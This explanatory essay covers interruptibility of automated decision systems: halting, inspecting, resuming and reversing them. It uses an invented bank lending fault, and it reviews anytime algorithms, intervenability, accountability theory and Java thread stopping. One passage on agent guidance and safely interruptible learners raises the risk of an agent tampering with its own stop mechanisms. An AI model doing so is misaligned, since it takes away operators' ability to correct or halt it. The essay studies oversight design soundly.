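# Interruptibility of AI decision-making: halting an algorithm and inspecting how it decides

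## What does it mean for an AI decision process to be interruptible?

A decision process is interruptible if a human operator can halt it while it is running and inspect how it was deciding. The process may be a program that scores loan applications, a robot that sorts parcels, or an AI model that books travel and pays for it. The operator must have both the authority and the technical means to step in, so a customer does not qualify, nor does a manager without system access. Much of the interest in interruptibility comes from debates about accountability, which means that one party must answer to another for its conduct and may face consequences. But computer scientists were writing about algorithms that tolerate interruption in the 1980s for reasons unrelated to accountability, and several of the meanings they gave the word do not involve inspection.

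### Halting, inspecting, resuming, reversing

Halting a process means stopping it from computing or acting further, either temporarily (a pause) or permanently (termination). Inspecting it means examining the inputs, intermediate state, records and reasons behind a decision. Resuming means letting a halted process continue from where it stopped, which often requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the process's state. Reversing, or rollback, means undoing effects the process had before the halt.

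A machine can allow people to pause it, halt it, inspect its decisions or reverse them without allowing the rest. Someone who shuts a laptop's lid pauses its programs and can resume them the next morning without learning what they were doing. Pulling the plug on a server halts it but also erases its working memory, so there may be nothing to resume and far less to inspect. An auditor who reads last month's decisions can inspect them but cannot halt anything. A shop that refunds a card payment reverses it without stopping the payment network.

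The differences matter more when decisions come quickly. Suppose a bank's lending system decides ten applications a minute. For each one, it fetches a credit record, computes the probability that the applicant will repay, compares it with a threshold, and then pays out the loan or sends a refusal. At 10:00, a faulty software update causes the system to give each applicant the credit record of the previous person in the queue. A loan officer notices at 10:20, after the fault has affected 200 people.

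The officer could hold the application on her screen, but that protects one applicant while ten more go through every minute. She could instead stop the whole service, which protects everyone still to come but makes 600 people an hour wait. Some of them need the money that day to complete a house purchase. So the bank needs a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system causes no further harm. A blank web page would be a poor safe state, and a queue that human staff work through would be better.

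Neither step corrects the decisions already made for the 200 applicants. To undo those decisions, the bank must first find out which ones were wrong, because some applicants got the right answer by luck, such as someone with good credit who was given the record of another person with good credit. A wrong refusal is fairly easy to withdraw, unless the applicant has already borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. After a wrong approval, the money has left the bank and may have been spent. If the officer restarts the service without inspecting it, the mix-up continues with applicant 201.

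### In the loop and over the loop

The bank could have put a human in the loop, which means the process cannot continue without a human step. If an officer must sign every decision and needs three minutes for each, an hour's 600 applications take 1,800 minutes of work, or thirty officers working without breaks. With a human over the loop, the process runs by itself while somebody watches and may intervene. One officer might be enough, but the process keeps making decisions until that officer notices a problem.

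*Formalizing Interruptible Algorithms for Human over-the-loop Analytics* (Graham, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the same trade-off in data mining, the automated search for patterns in large data sets. Algorithms that stop and ask a person for guidance have often produced cleaner groupings of the data than algorithms that run alone, but they sit idle whenever the person is away. In practice, systems mix the two approaches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with less autonomous systems pausing more often for approval. The bank might require a signature for large loans but not for small ones.

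A human in the loop can always halt a case by withholding their signature, but this does not by itself let them inspect how the algorithm decided. If an officer's screen shows only the word "refuse" and a probability of 0.31, she can block the decision but cannot see that the credit record belongs to someone else.

### What there is to halt

"The AI" at the bank can mean a model, a system or a learning algorithm, and these stop in different ways. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes international standards that define a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. At the bank, the model is the formula that turns a credit record into a probability of repayment. The AI system contains the model and everything built around it, including the steps that fetch records and pay out money. The learning algorithm is the procedure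 that produced the model by adjusting its numbers until its predictions fitted many past loans. It may have run once, last year, or it may still be running and changing the model as new repayments come in.

A single score takes a fraction of a second, so nobody can interrupt one partway through. The officer instead halts the system. The model was working as designed that morning, and the error was in the fetching step. Halting the learning algorithm would have achieved even less, because that stops the model from changing but lets the current version keep making decisions.

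AI agents are different because they work on a task over a long period. The standards define an agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which covers even quite simple machines. In current usage, an AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can carry out actions over many steps rather than only produce text. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a repeating loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. The software that runs this loop and executes the tools is called the harness. If the bank handed its lending to an agent, the agent might write to an employer to confirm a salary, order a house valuation, and decide once the replies arrived. An application could then take hours, and the bank could stop the process at many points. The natural place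 to stop it is the harness, because the model's output can't affect the outside world without it.

### Four uses of one word

The oldest of the main technical uses comes from research on planning under time pressure. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right, but a right answer that comes too late is useless. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a scheduler can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. They named these anytime algorithms.

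Let V(t) be the value of the answer after t seconds of computing. An ordinary procedure needs some fixed time T, so V(t) is 0 until T and then jumps to its full value, and stopping the procedure even a moment early wastes the work. For an anytime algorithm, V(t) rises with t, typically fast at first and then more slowly. To share one processor among several objects on the belt, the scheduler can work backwards from the last deadline, giving each small slice of time to the object whose V is rising fastest among those that will still be on the belt during that slice.

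*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when a system contains several anytime algorithms, in domains where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the expense. Some later writers reserve "interruptible" for algorithms that can handle being stopped without notice, and call those that must be given a deadline in advance "contract" algorithms.

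An anytime version of the bank's lending system, halted at twenty past ten, would return its best estimate so far, but that estimate would be about the wrong person. Graham and colleagues point out more generally that extra running time only refines the result of the settings the algorithm started with, so if those were wrong, the analyst has to start again. They therefore call an algorithm interruptible if someone can change its data, model or hyperparameters (the settings a person chooses before learning begins) during a run. The change must also take less computing than a fresh run, a comparison they express as an "interruptibility index". For example, an analyst sorting customers into groups might spot a faulty record after three hours, correct it, and let the run continue. The researchers' design includes commands to pause the algorithm and inspect the model. They restrict the idea to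 runs of hours or days, because people are too slow to intervene in shorter ones.

One objection comes from the computer scientist Pauli Miettinen, who warned that a user who can steer a search will steer it towards what she already expects to find. The same worry applies to lending. A loan officer who stops the system each time it approves somebody she would have refused is putting her own judgement back into the decision, along with any prejudices, rather than correcting faults.

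A third use of the term concerns machines that keep learning while people interrupt them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call a learner safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions do not in the long run distort what it learns to do when left alone. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats this as part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building advanced AI that lets its makers correct their mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong's example of a warehouse robot that has to come in out of the rain inspired Graham and colleagues to write about data mining, where the word took on a quite different meaning.

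The newest use of the term comes from guidance on AI agents. In a 2026 international account of agent risks, interruptibility means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. This is wider than the definition at the head of this section because it includes reversal, but narrower because inspection falls under separate principles about keeping records and making an agent's reasoning understandable.

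| Use of "interruptible" | Halt | Inspect | Resume | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime algorithm | At any moment | Only the answer so far | Yes | No |
| Algorithm open to change in mid-run | Pause at points where a change is safe | Yes | Yes, with the change in place | No |
| Safely interruptible learner | Operator overrides its behaviour for a time | Not required | Yes | No |
| Interruptible AI agent | Pause, redirect or stop | Under separate principles | After a pause | Yes |

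Only the data-mining sense of "interruptible" includes both halting and inspection, and its purpose is to save analysts' time. So a reader who sees a product described as "interruptible" learns little about whether anyone could find out why it refused a loan.

### Intervenability

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines a system as intervenable if it has an interface through which people can notice that something needs changing, change it for a limited time or a single case, and hand control back. The time limit distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. For example, the brake assistant in trucks sometimes brakes needlessly when cars pull in ahead from a slip road, and some drivers switch it off there and forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset period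 and signal when it resumes. Restarting after an emergency stop can also be slow and costly, so people hesitate to use one and let a doubtful process run.

Reconfiguration differs from intervention in that it is permanent. Turning the knob on an office coffee machine to get one stronger cup is an intervention. If the next person's coffee also comes out strong, someone has reconfigured the machine. Changing the preset makes sense when nearly everyone turns the knob.

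Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. The levels cover both machines under continuous control and systems that decide case by case. The middle column below gives Herrmann's own examples for cars and homes, and the right-hand column applies the levels to the invented bank.

| Level | Continuous control | Case decisions at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interrupt or reject, then resume | Automatic parking waits until a group of children has passed | An application waits until someone has checked the credit record |
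| 2. Take over in detail | The driver steers past a construction site | The officer overturns one refusal |
| 3. Change data, thresholds or rules for now | The car goes slower through fine scenery | The officer puts in the right record and the system decides again |
| 4. Change something to see what happens | A higher alarm threshold tests whether a heating alarm was needed | The officer varies the income figure to find where a refusal becomes an approval |
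| 5. Change what happens later | Garden watering is lower for some days | All applications that rely on one credit agency wait until it repairs its data |
| 6. Change several linked processes | Several appliances wait until the sun is back | A firm's loan and its owner's mortgage wait together, since each affects the other |

No experiments support the ranking. Herrmann derived it from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface on which to test it. Some of the order looks doubtful, because steering through roadworks is surely harder than asking the car to slow down, even if the scale measures planning rather than exertion, as Herrmann intends.

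The lending fault shows two other limits. None of the six levels covers decisions that have already taken effect, such as the 200, although Herrmann lists the ability to undo effects among the requirements for a good interface. Automatic resumption, which is sensible for a forgetful truck driver, would be harmful at the bank. If the service restarted by itself after fifteen minutes with the records still mixed up, it would again misjudge up to ten people a minute. When a fault persists, the halt has to last until someone has reconfigured the system.

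Herrmann also holds that the powers of review and intervention are "inseparable". The laptop and the auditor show that this is false as a description of machines, but it makes better sense as a claim about control. To control a machine, a person must be able to act on the faults they see, and without seeing the fault they can only guess how to intervene. Herrmann considers the objection that a driver can stop a self-parking car from rolling over a tree's roots without knowing how the parking software works. Herrmann answers that the driver should still know whether a camera is dirty or the software takes no account of trees, because that determines which intervention would help.

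That seems right for the higher levels but too strong for the lowest. An officer who sees three strange refusals in a row at 10:05 has good reason to stop the service at once, before anyone knows about the mixed-up records, and doing so would limit the fault to about 50 people instead of 200. But if she moved straight to level 3 and lowered the threshold because she thought the system had become too strict, it would approve more people, still based on somebody else's credit record.

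## Why should accountability require a power to halt and inspect?

The need to protect applicants and the bank's money would give the loan officer a practical reason to stop the faulty service even if the bank answered to nobody. Accountability is a separate reason, because a bank cannot properly answer for what its lending system does unless it can halt and inspect the system. This argument draws largely on papers published between 2017 and 2023 by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and his co-authors. None of the papers makes the whole argument, and they support the power to inspect much more directly than the power to halt.

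### The same problem in robots and in software

*Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) begins with robots that classify people, such as a security robot that sorts passers-by into threats and non-threats and a companion robot that assigns an emotion to its user. The law dealt with similar judgements long before such robots existed. American credit statutes of the 1970s entitle consumers to a notice of the reasons when a lender turns them down, even if an automated score decided the outcome. A 1995 European directive gave people the right to know the "logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

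Wachter and colleagues argue that algorithms, AI and robots raise the same accountability problems, whatever their mix of hardware, software and data, and that regulating them separately is dangerous. They compare a security robot with predictive policing software. Both use automated processing to identify threats, and both serve public safety, so people have the same reason to want to understand them.

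Robots and software are more alike in what inspection requires than in what halting requires. A person marked as a threat would ask for much the same records whether a robot or a program had marked them. But halting a lending service makes applicants wait, while halting a self-driving car in the fast lane may kill its passengers. A common rule could require every machine to have a safe state, but engineers would still have to work out what that state was for each one.

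The paper also points out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) safeguards people against automated decisions only when those decisions are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. In risky fields such as transport, people are reluctant to remove humans from decisions entirely. But if a human stays involved, the decision may no longer count as "solely" automated, so the safeguards may not apply. Wachter and colleagues call this ironic, because a precaution meant to keep people in charge could make the system less accountable.

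Suppose the bank made an officer click "confirm" on all ten decisions each minute. She would have six seconds for each, too little to check a credit record, yet the bank could argue that a human had made the decision. That argument is weaker for an officer over the loop, who can halt the system but takes part in no particular decision. Token confirmation might therefore deprive applicants of safeguards that they need not lose under a power to halt, although later court rulings have narrowed this loophole.

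The paper closes with three research questions:

1. How can designers make systems that people can interpret without sacrificing performance? The paper suggests simplified stand-in models, or rules extracted from the original.
2. How can inscrutable systems still be transparent and accountable? Here the candidates are certification before use and audits of the algorithm.
3. How can regulators identify parallels between emerging systems, so that they can set accountability requirements to suit each system and context?

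These questions concern understanding, testing and classifying systems. The paper never uses the word "interruptibility" or calls for a way to stop a system. Support for halting has to come from Floridi's other work.

### Delegation that people can take back

Part of the answer comes from *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), the report of a European expert committee that Floridi chaired. The committee compared the 47 principles in six existing sets of AI principles and condensed them into five. Four are the standard principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice.

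In medicine, autonomy means that patients decide about their own treatment. People willingly hand some decisions to AI, so Floridi and colleagues propose a "decide-to-delegate" model. People keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and may delegate others for reasons such as efficacy, but any delegation "should remain overridable in principle". Their example is a pilot who switches off the autopilot and takes back full control.

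"In principle" is a weak requirement. The bank's directors can override the lending system in principle by voting to replace it next quarter, whereas the pilot can act within seconds. The report also calls for the autonomy of machines to be "intrinsically reversible", which means that people can take the job back. This doesn't guarantee rollback, so the effects of what the machine has already done may remain. When the loan officer switches lending to human staff, the switch doesn't recover the money lent before 10:20.

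The committee's fifth principle, which has no counterpart in medical ethics, is explicability. It combines intelligibility (an answer to "how does it work?") with accountability (an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"). Floridi and colleagues argue that people cannot sensibly choose whether to delegate a decision to an AI unless they know how it would act in their place. When something goes wrong, holding the right people to account also requires some understanding of why it happened. The report recommends clear explanations of socially significant decisions, scrutiny of algorithms in court, audits, and a way for people to obtain redress, most of which would happen after the decision.

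### Accountability as answerability

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) defines accountability as a relation in which an agent must justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum supervises the agent, asks questions and passes judgement. The relation usually arises because somebody has delegated a task to the agent. "Agent" here means a person or organisation that acts for others, not an AI agent. In the paper's example, the agent is a bank that uses AI to grant loans, and the forum is a customer. The bank must answer for its creditworthiness algorithm if the data behind it were discriminatory. The customer asks for an explanation and may get a revised decision.

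Novelli and colleagues argue that answerability requires three conditions. Authority recognition means the agent accepts that the forum is entitled to an account, because otherwise any account it gives is a favour. Interrogation means the agent is open to outside scrutiny, since an agent that answers only to itself is not accountable. Limitation of power means the forum can monitor the agent's performance and evaluate the results, which restrains the agent from using its delegated power arbitrarily.

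Monitoring and evaluating a system does not halt it. The paper does list suspensions and prohibitions among the possible consequences of an assessment, and it allows oversight to include control of decision-making in advance. But such a suspension comes at the end of an inquiry. At 10:20 the officer has made no inquiry, and she needs to stop the service to have time for one.

### The combined argument

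The following argument is a reconstruction. It joins claims from these papers and adds steps that none of them states.

1. An organisation that delegates decisions to an automated process remains accountable for them.
2. Being accountable means being answerable, which requires authority recognition, interrogation and limitation of power.
3. Interrogation produces real answers only if somebody can inspect how the process reached its decisions.
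4. Delegated power has a real limit only if somebody can halt the process that exercises it.
5. An organisation cannot give outsiders answers or assurances that its own operators have no means of obtaining.
6. So accountability for delegated decisions requires operators who can halt the process and inspect how it was deciding.

The bank case supports the claim that the organisation remains accountable. A software firm wrote the faulty update, an engineer installed it, a credit agency supplied the records, and a manager chose the system. Novelli and colleagues warn that with so many contributors, nobody may feel obliged to prevent harm. The applicants dealt only with the bank, which chose to use the system. Holding the bank accountable gives them someone to complain to, and the bank can then pursue the software firm.

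Accountability, defined as answerability, also requires an organization to recognize that it owes someone an account, and interruptibility does nothing to secure that recognition. A bank with perfect records and a working stop button can still refuse to show the records to anyone, on the ground that it owes no one an account. The power to halt and inspect is therefore necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Recognition matters inside the bank too, because the stop button is of little use to the officer if her manager would discipline her for making 600 people an hour wait.

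### Could the bank answer without inspecting?

Suppose that at 10:07 the system refuses an applicant with good credit, and she asks the bank why. Without access to that particular decision, the bank can tell her only that she scored 0.31, which is below the threshold. Wachter and colleagues expected the GDPR's right of access to require no more than a general, easily understood overview of how a system works. Such an overview would mislead her, because it would describe a system that fetches the right person's record, when in her case it fetched someone else's. To find the fault, somebody has to pull up her case and look at the input.

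The bank could instead have a member of staff decide her application afresh and give good reasons for the new decision. After all, nobody inspects the brain of a human loan officer. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) similarly notes that for human decision-makers, an unrelated justification of the result can be enough.

However, justifying the result can leave the system's fault in place. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Scott Robbins (2019) imagines a chess player who makes an excellent move because it gives the board a pleasing balance. The move is good, but nobody should take that player's advice about the next one. Similarly, the bank's system approved some creditworthy people only by luck. A fresh review would confirm those approvals without revealing the fault. A new decision can therefore correct one person's outcome, but the bank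 cannot answer for its own conduct without inspecting how the system decided.

Inspection does not always require understanding everything inside the model. At the bank, it would be enough to see whose record the system had used. If the formula had been at fault, for instance by marking down everyone from one district, the inputs would have looked normal, and the bank would have had to rely on methods for explaining models, which have limits.

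### Would inspection afterwards be enough?

The weakest step in the reconstruction is the one from limiting power to halting. Inspection after the fact can limit people's power, since a loan officer who knows that an auditor will read her files in December behaves differently in June, but the bank's lending system does not change its output because an audit is coming. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports an earlier proposal by Floridi and J. W. Sanders that AI can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting the lending system would stop the harm, but the prospect of deletion would not have made the system more careful beforehand. Deterrence therefore has to work on the bank, and a bank that fears a fine for wrong decisions has good reason to want a way to stop them.

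How much a halt adds depends on how fast the process makes decisions and how many of them people can undo. If a faulty process makes r decisions a minute for t minutes, and a share q of them cause losses that nobody can recover, the irreversible damage is r × t × q decisions. Suppose half the bank's decisions are approvals, and a fifth of those send money to people who should not have had it and cannot repay it, so q is 0.1. Halting at 10:20 leaves 10 × 20 × 0.1 = 20 bad loans. If the bank waits for an inspection at 18:00, it has 480, which is 24 times as many, even if the inspection is excellent and the bank answers every question honestly.

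A different lender might decide ten mortgage applications a week and wait fourteen days before paying out. A careful review every Friday would catch each error before any money moved, so an emergency stop would add very little.

There are also ways to limit a process without stopping it. Before anyone knows of a fault, the bank could cap automatic loans at £2,000 or payouts at fifty an hour. These caps limit the damage even when no officer is watching, so the premise about halting is too strong. Halting is needed where decisions come faster than reviewers can work, some of their effects are irreversible, and caps tight enough to contain the damage would make the service useless. Ordinary online lending fits that description fairly well.

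### Is a halt worth anything without understanding?

A bank might give its officer a stop button but no access to records. She could still limit the damage to applicants, as the early stop at 10:05 would have done, but the button would help less with accountability. She could tell the 10:07 applicant that the service had stopped, but not whether the refusal was wrong. She would also have no good way to decide when to restart the service, and if she waited for certainty, she would never restart it.

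Halting an algorithm is also a use of power over other people. If a bank officer stops lending on the morning a buyer has to complete on a house, the buyer may lose the house. If the officer cannot give a reason, nobody can tell whether she acted out of prudence, on a whim, or out of dislike for the people the system had begun to approve. She should have to account for her decision, just as the algorithm's decisions must be accounted for. In an emergency, she should be able to halt the system first and give her reasons later, but she cannot have reasons to give unless she can inspect it.

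This fits the link Floridi and colleagues draw between delegation and explicability. Taking a decision back from an algorithm makes sense only if whatever replaces it is likely to do better. The officer's staff might take three minutes over each application and make more mistakes than a system that was working properly. Unless she knows what has gone wrong with the system, she cannot compare it with her staff.

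### Whose questions does the power serve?

In the loan example of Novelli and colleagues, the bank has to answer to the customer. But the officer who holds the button works for the bank, so the reconstruction gives the powers to halt and inspect to the side that is supposed to be under scrutiny. This seems odd at first, and the premise that outsiders depend on operators is meant to address it.

Lechterman offers some support. People harmed by AI are entitled to demand an account and seek redress, but the people who build and run a system must be able to hold it to account first, because otherwise nobody else realistically could. When the help desk passes a customer's question to the officer, she can't answer it unless she can open the system's records. Robbins also puts the operator first, but on grounds of expertise. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her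 can't tell whether it justified a refusal, whereas someone who knows lending can judge that and overrule the decision.

The support covers only part of what applicants need. Lechterman cites research on the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the lending bank's officers might halt and inspect the algorithm whenever the bank was losing money, but never when applicants were. The wrong refusals at 10:07 cost the bank a little interest, but the applicants might lose a home because of them. So outsiders need rights of their own, such as a right to an explanation or to make a complaint that can trigger an inspection. Interruptibility lets the bank honour those rights.

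### Do all AI systems need explaining?

Robbins argues against requiring AI to be explicable, because the need for an explanation belongs to a decision, not to whatever made it. A parent asks a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but doesn't mind if she cannot say why she started to dance, and nobody concludes from the first case that children must be explicable. Likewise, a refused loan calls for an explanation because of its effect on the applicant, whether a person or a program refused it.

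Many uses of AI would then need no explanation. When a fraud detector flags a payment, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase, and people only need the detector to be accurate. Another of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised cardiac arrest with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human call-takers, and was 30 seconds faster on average. A rule that banned the program for failing to give reasons would lead to more deaths.

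This point is persuasive about explanation, and Floridi and colleagues partly meet it by asking for explanations of "socially significant" decisions. It does not apply to halting, because a running process can do serious harm through decisions that are each trivial. One wrongly locked card is a nuisance that needs no explanation, but an update that locks every card in the country on a Saturday afternoon strands people at petrol stations and pharmacies.

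The emergency program is a similar case. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because any cardiac arrest it misses would also have gone unnoticed without it. In a footnote, Robbins concedes the philosopher Seumas Miller's worry that call-takers may come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that the caller's case is not a cardiac arrest. If that began to happen, a hospital service would need to be able to switch the program off, whether or not anyone could explain how it recognises cardiac arrests.

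The paper's title refers to a second argument, which applies directly to lending. People can use an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that a bank that knows this doesn't need machine learning, because it can write those considerations into a conventional program whose rules anyone can read. An opaque learned model should therefore never make decisions that need explanations, such as refusing a loan.

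The first of the bank's two answers is that knowing which considerations are acceptable does not settle how much each should count. A lender may be sure that income, debts and past repayments are all relevant but not know how many missed payments a high salary should offset. A learning algorithm can estimate this kind of trade-off from past loans. Robbins could reply that the bank should then publish the estimated weights as a simple points table, and for consumer lending that may well be the better system.

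The other answer is that the old-fashioned program would also have received the wrong person's record at 10:00. It would have applied its readable rules to that record and refused the same kind of applicant for the wrong reason, ten times a minute. Simple rules would make the inspection quicker, but the bank would still need to stop the service and carry out the inspection.

Lechterman argues that accountability mainly checks conduct against standards people have already settled and cannot supply those standards, a limit that affects both sides of this dispute. Everybody agrees that a lender should use the right person's record, so the officer knows what to do once she sees the mix-up. If she had instead found that the model gave some weight to an applicant's district, the inspection would not have been enough for her to judge whether that was fair.

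### Judging a system by its purpose

Kroll thinks calling machines inscrutable is a category error. People build each system for a purpose and decide that it is fit for use, so others can examine that decision even when the mechanism is hard to follow. Reviewers can ask what the designers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. They can also measure the system's inputs, its outputs and what happens to people afterwards. For example, a credit model might rely on a correlation between dressing well and repaying loans more often. A proper review would reject that correlation as a basis for lending, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

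Kroll argues that explanations of single decisions are a poor substitute because wrong outputs come with explanations too, and people tend to believe what a computer tells them. For example, an explanation program might attribute the bank's 10:07 refusal to "high debt relative to income". That would describe the record correctly but not the applicant, and a busy officer would probably accept it.

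But the purpose and design of the lending system were sound. An update introduced the fault, long after the system had been judged fit for use. Broad measurements would not have revealed it either. The system judged each applicant on the previous person's record, so it scored nearly the same set of records as on a normal morning, and the share of approvals hardly changed. If people join the queue in random order, a decision based on the previous person's record is unrelated to the applicant's own sex or race. Any usual gap in approvals between groups would therefore shrink towards zero, and an auditor looking for discrimination might report an improvement.

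A check that compared each decision with the applicant's own record would expose the fault at once. Kroll endorses reviewing the inputs and outputs of individual decisions, which would allow such a check and counts as inspection in the sense used here. The objection therefore succeeds against the view that inspection must mean a readable account of the model's inner workings, but it does not refute the broader premise. Kroll also concedes that good audit data will not create accountability by themselves, because the authorities may fail to act on them. Someone has to be able to act, and when the process is still running, the most urgent action is often to stop it.

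### Certificates and audits as substitutes

Certification and "black-box" auditing, which tests a system through its inputs and outputs, are meant to provide accountability without inspecting how the system works. Wachter and colleagues thought both needed further development and did not settle whether black-box methods would satisfy the law. For some purposes, these methods work better than a stop button, which an officer can use only after something has gone wrong. If the bank had been required to test every update with a few dummy applicants before installing it, the test would have revealed the mix-up within a minute, and none of the 200 people would have been harmed.

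Yet a certificate covers the system that the examiners tested. It is little evidence of how the system will perform after an untested update, or in an economy where the old loans no longer predict the new ones. Drug regulators handle the same difficulty by approving a drug before sale, collecting reports of side effects afterwards, and withdrawing it if necessary. Floridi and colleagues recommend a monitoring system for AI modelled on the one for drugs, alongside audits and certification. Monitoring would be much less useful if nobody could take the product out of use.

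### Giving the operator grounds to object

Even with the power to halt and inspect, the officer cannot inspect every decision at ten a minute, and she has no reason to halt a service that looks normal. The reconstruction leaves out this problem. Work on contestability has usually focused on the person affected by a decision, who wants to challenge a refusal. Operator contestability, an idea from 2025, extends this work to the people who run a system, who must be able to challenge its decisions if they are to answer for them.

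One way to provide those means is to build "defeaters" into the system. In the theory of knowledge, a defeater is information that removes a person's justification for believing something. An undercutting defeater indicates that the system is unreliable in a particular case. At the bank, it could be an alert that the name on the credit record differs from the name on the application. This alert would have gone off with the first faulty application, a few seconds after 10:00. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a rough estimate from the applicant's own bank statements that differs sharply from the score.

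The premises about inspecting and halting should therefore also require that an operator have some evidence, case by case, of when to use these two powers. Checking that evidence takes time. If the alerts were wrong for only 2 per cent of applications, the officer would face twelve false alarms an hour. At five minutes each, they would fill the whole hour, and she would soon learn to dismiss them without checking. Designers can also build defeaters only for errors they have thought of. A name check, for example, exists because somebody thought two people's records might get mixed up. For faults nobody thought of, the officer has only her own suspicion, the records and the stop button.

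## How can a running algorithm be halted, examined and resumed?

When a loan officer presses the stop button while a lending program is partway through an application, a clean halt lets the program run on to a point where stopping does no damage. The software around it then saves its state. The officer can now inspect the program and decide whether to resume it unchanged, resume it with a change, or terminate it.

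### Why not stop at once?

To pay out a £5,000 loan, the program subtracts £5,000 from the bank's lending account and then adds it to the applicant's. If the program stops between these two entries, the money has left one account without reaching the other. A database can group the entries into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. This protects only what is inside the database, so it can't undo a payment notice the program may already have sent to another bank.

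Early versions of the programming language Java let one part of a program stop another at almost any instruction. These parts, called threads, run at the same time and often share data. While a thread changes shared data, it holds a lock that keeps other threads away until the data are consistent again. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains why Java's developers removed the stop command. Stopping a thread released all its locks, so other threads could use half-changed data. No warning appeared, and the errors might surface hours or days later. A programmer could in theory catch the stop and repair the data, but the stop could arrive at almost any line of code, and a second one could interrupt the repair.

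OpenJDK recommends a stop request instead. The operator's button sets a variable that the thread checks regularly. When the thread finds the request, it finishes what it is doing and exits in an orderly way. In the lending program, the check belongs after the program makes both entries for one loan and before it fetches the next credit record.

This kind of stop works only if the running code checks for it, and a thread stuck waiting for a credit agency to reply never reaches the check. Java has a separate signal for interrupting such waits, but OpenJDK acknowledges that no technique works in every case. The bank therefore also needs a cruder method, such as cutting the program's power or network connection, and staff who can repair half-finished records afterwards.

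A pause command waits at most as long as the time between checks. If the bank handles its ten applications a minute one after another, the program reaches a safe point every six seconds. *Towards Interactive, Adaptive and Result-aware Big Data Analytics* (2022) describes Amber, a system that processes large data sets on many machines. Each working unit receives data and commands in the same queue, so a pause command could wait behind thousands of records. Amber divides the work into small pieces and handles commands between them, which brings the delay below a second. Its units still respond to commands while paused, so a user can check how many records a unit has processed or change its settings before resuming. Users can also set conditional breakpoints, which pause the job automatically when, for example, a record arrives in the wrong format. With a breakpoint of this kind, the bank's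 program would halt automatically when it found a name mismatch, instead of only raising an alert.

### Critical sections and the interruptibility index

Graham and colleagues made an early attempt to formalize this for data mining. In their design, a programmer marks "critical sections" in the algorithm, where it is safe to change the data or the model. (In operating systems, the term usually means almost the opposite, code that nothing else may disturb.) User commands wait in a queue until the algorithm reaches a critical section, and the algorithm then stops while the system carries them out.

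The design borrows the term "system calls" for these commands. `pause` halts the algorithm, `inspect` fetches the model for display, and `hupdate` changes a hyperparameter. Other calls add, remove or correct a data record. `rewind` returns the display to an earlier frame but does not roll back the algorithm.

The worked example is k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these steps until the centres stop moving. The critical section comes at the start of each round, when no point is partway through being reassigned.

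The interruptibility index of Graham and colleagues is the computing cost of the whole algorithm, O(A), divided by the cost of the change, O(C):

I = O(A) / O(C)

An interruptible algorithm needs an index above 1. Suppose the bank sorts n = 1,000,000 customers into k = 10 groups in 50 rounds, using d facts about each customer. Every round compares every customer with every centre on all d facts, so the whole run costs about n × k × 50 × d. Correcting one customer's record costs about d. The d cancels:

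I = (1,000,000 × 10 × 50 × d) / d = 500,000,000

The index of 500 million compares the correction alone with a complete run, so it doesn't measure how much the analyst saves. Her choice is between correcting the record and continuing, and correcting it and starting again. If she continues, the algorithm still has to converge, which may take extra rounds. If she steps in after round 40 and the centres need 30 more rounds to settle, while a restart would take 50, she saves 20 rounds, and the useful ratio is 50/30, or about 1.7. Correcting one customer in a group of 100,000 would barely move a centre and might add no rounds. Correcting 200,000 customers could take nearly as much computation as a restart. K-means can also settle on different groupings from different starting points, so the continued run might end with a worse answer than a fresh one.

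The index is also 500,000,000 for adding an eleventh group, because placing one new centre takes only about d operations. But the extra group adds a tenth to the computation in every remaining round. Graham and colleagues recognize that changing k takes more computation, although their index does not reflect it.

Delay is missing as well. If the 50 rounds take five hours, each lasts six minutes, and a request that just misses a critical section waits almost six minutes. Checking after every 10,000 customers would cut the wait to under four seconds. Partway through a round, though, some customers have new groups and others still have their old ones. The analyst could safely pause and inspect the algorithm then, but it would be a poor time to change the number of groups.

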